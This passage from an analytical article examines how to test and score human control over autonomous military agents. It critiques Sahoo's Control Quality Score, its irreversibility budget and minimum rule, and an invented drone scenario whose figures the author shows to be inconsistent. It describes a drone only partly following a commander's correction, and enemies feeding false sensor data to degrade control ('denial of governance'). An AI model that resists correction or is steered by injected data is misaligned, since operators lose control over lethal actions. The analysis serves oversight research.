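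Testing people is slower still. In the earlier example, reviewers caught 80% of errors at 30 nominations an hour but only 60% when the pace doubled. To have a good chance of detecting that drop, testers need about 80 errors at each pace. If 5% of nominations are wrong, the team would have to review 1,600 nominations at each pace, which would take 53 hours at the slower pace and 27 hours at the faster one.

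Planting occasional wrong nominations in the reviewers' ordinary work would give a more realistic result than a test in which half the nominations are wrong. Such a test would save time, but the reviewers would soon notice the high error rate and become more suspicious than they would be in a war. They may also be more careful if they know they are being tested. Planting errors in ordinary work would require a safeguard, outside the reviewers' control, that stops a planted target from ever reaching a weapon.

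Even good test results won't settle whether the level of human judgement is "appropriate". The directive doesn't specify what share of errors reviewers should catch, how long they should have or how often they should be able to stop an attack. The Pentagon could create a standard that a weapon could fail by setting these figures for each type of mission before testing began, because if it chose them afterwards, it could describe almost any result as appropriate.

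### Scoring control during a mission

Tests before fielding can't show how far software agents will still understand and follow their operator two hours into a mission. In *The Controllability Trap*, Subramanyam Sahoo proposes measuring this control continuously with a Control Quality Score, which combines six measures, each from 0 to 1.

| Measure | How Sahoo calculates it |
|---|---|
| Interpretation | How closely the agent's understanding of instructions matches what the operator meant |
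| Correction | How much the agent changes its behaviour after a correction, compared with the change intended |
| Beliefs | How small the largest gap is between the agent's confidence and the operator's on important questions |
| Irreversibility | How much of the agent's budget for irreversible actions is left |
| Check-in | How recently the operator and the agent confirmed the agent's state |
| Group | What fraction of the agents respond properly and behave as ordered |

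The overall score is the lowest of the six measures. An average could hide a serious problem, because five perfect measures and one of zero would average 0.83. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, people check on the agents more often. Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. As the score falls further, they suspend offensive actions and eventually return home, hold position or shut down. Software outside the agent enforces these restrictions, as an authorization gate would.

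The irreversibility budget limits how much irreversible action an agent can take before it needs new permission. Reading a database scores 0 points, while sending an authorization to release a weapon scores the maximum of 1. The software adds up the scores and makes the agent ask for new permission when the total reaches the budget. This could catch the harmless-looking steps that Oktenli warns can add up to serious harm.

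The minimum rule can block weapon releases that the budget was meant to allow, though. Suppose a drone has 5 points and spends them only on weapon releases. After three releases, it has 40% of its budget left, so its overall score cannot exceed 0.4. The drone may then take only reversible actions, even though its commander gave it enough points for five releases. The separate low-budget warning would not appear until less than 30% was left.

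Sahoo illustrates the framework with an invented mission. Eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data about an important target. The commander tells them to ignore it, but one drone moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the area. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs.

| Minute | Interpretation | Correction | Beliefs | Irreversibility | Check-in | Group | Score |
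|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 45 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | 0.86 |

The last score, 0.86 at minute 45, is inconsistent with the framework's rules. At minute 33, the drones have 71% of their budget left. The total spent never falls, so this measure can't rise above 0.71 unless somebody enlarges or resets the budget. The overall score can't either, because it is the lowest of the six measures. At minute 45 the drones should therefore still be under closer supervision, not back to normal operations. Sahoo lets commanders replenish the budget, but the scenario doesn't mention anyone doing so.

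The correction measure has a similar problem. Sahoo divides the drone's response by a target value, but the target appears to change during the scenario. At minute 28, a response of 0.4 gets a score of 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. Five minutes later, a response of 0.88 gets a score of 0.88, which implies a target of 1. If the target had been 1 throughout, the score at minute 28 would have been 0.40, on the edge of the range in which the drones must suspend all offensive actions.

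These errors could be fixed without abandoning the framework, but measuring the inputs would be harder. Sahoo gives no working method for scoring the gap between an agent's interpretation and what an officer meant, and acknowledges that all six measures need calibration. The belief measure also penalises disagreement regardless of who is right. On USS Vincennes, a low score might have prompted someone to check whether the airliner was really descending, but if the crew had explicitly overruled an agent built to Sahoo's design, it would have had to defer to them.

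An enemy could also feed the system false data to lower the score, so that the drones restrict themselves. Sahoo calls this *denial of governance*. One proposed defence is to vary the thresholds at random within approved ranges, so that an enemy can't predict them. But operators would then find it harder to predict when their own drones will stop, and testers would have to repeat their trials across the whole range.

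A simple remedy would be to show the irreversibility budget separately from measures that can recover. A commander who saw only a score of 0.86 and the words "normal operations" would not know that the drones had already used at least 29% of their original budget.
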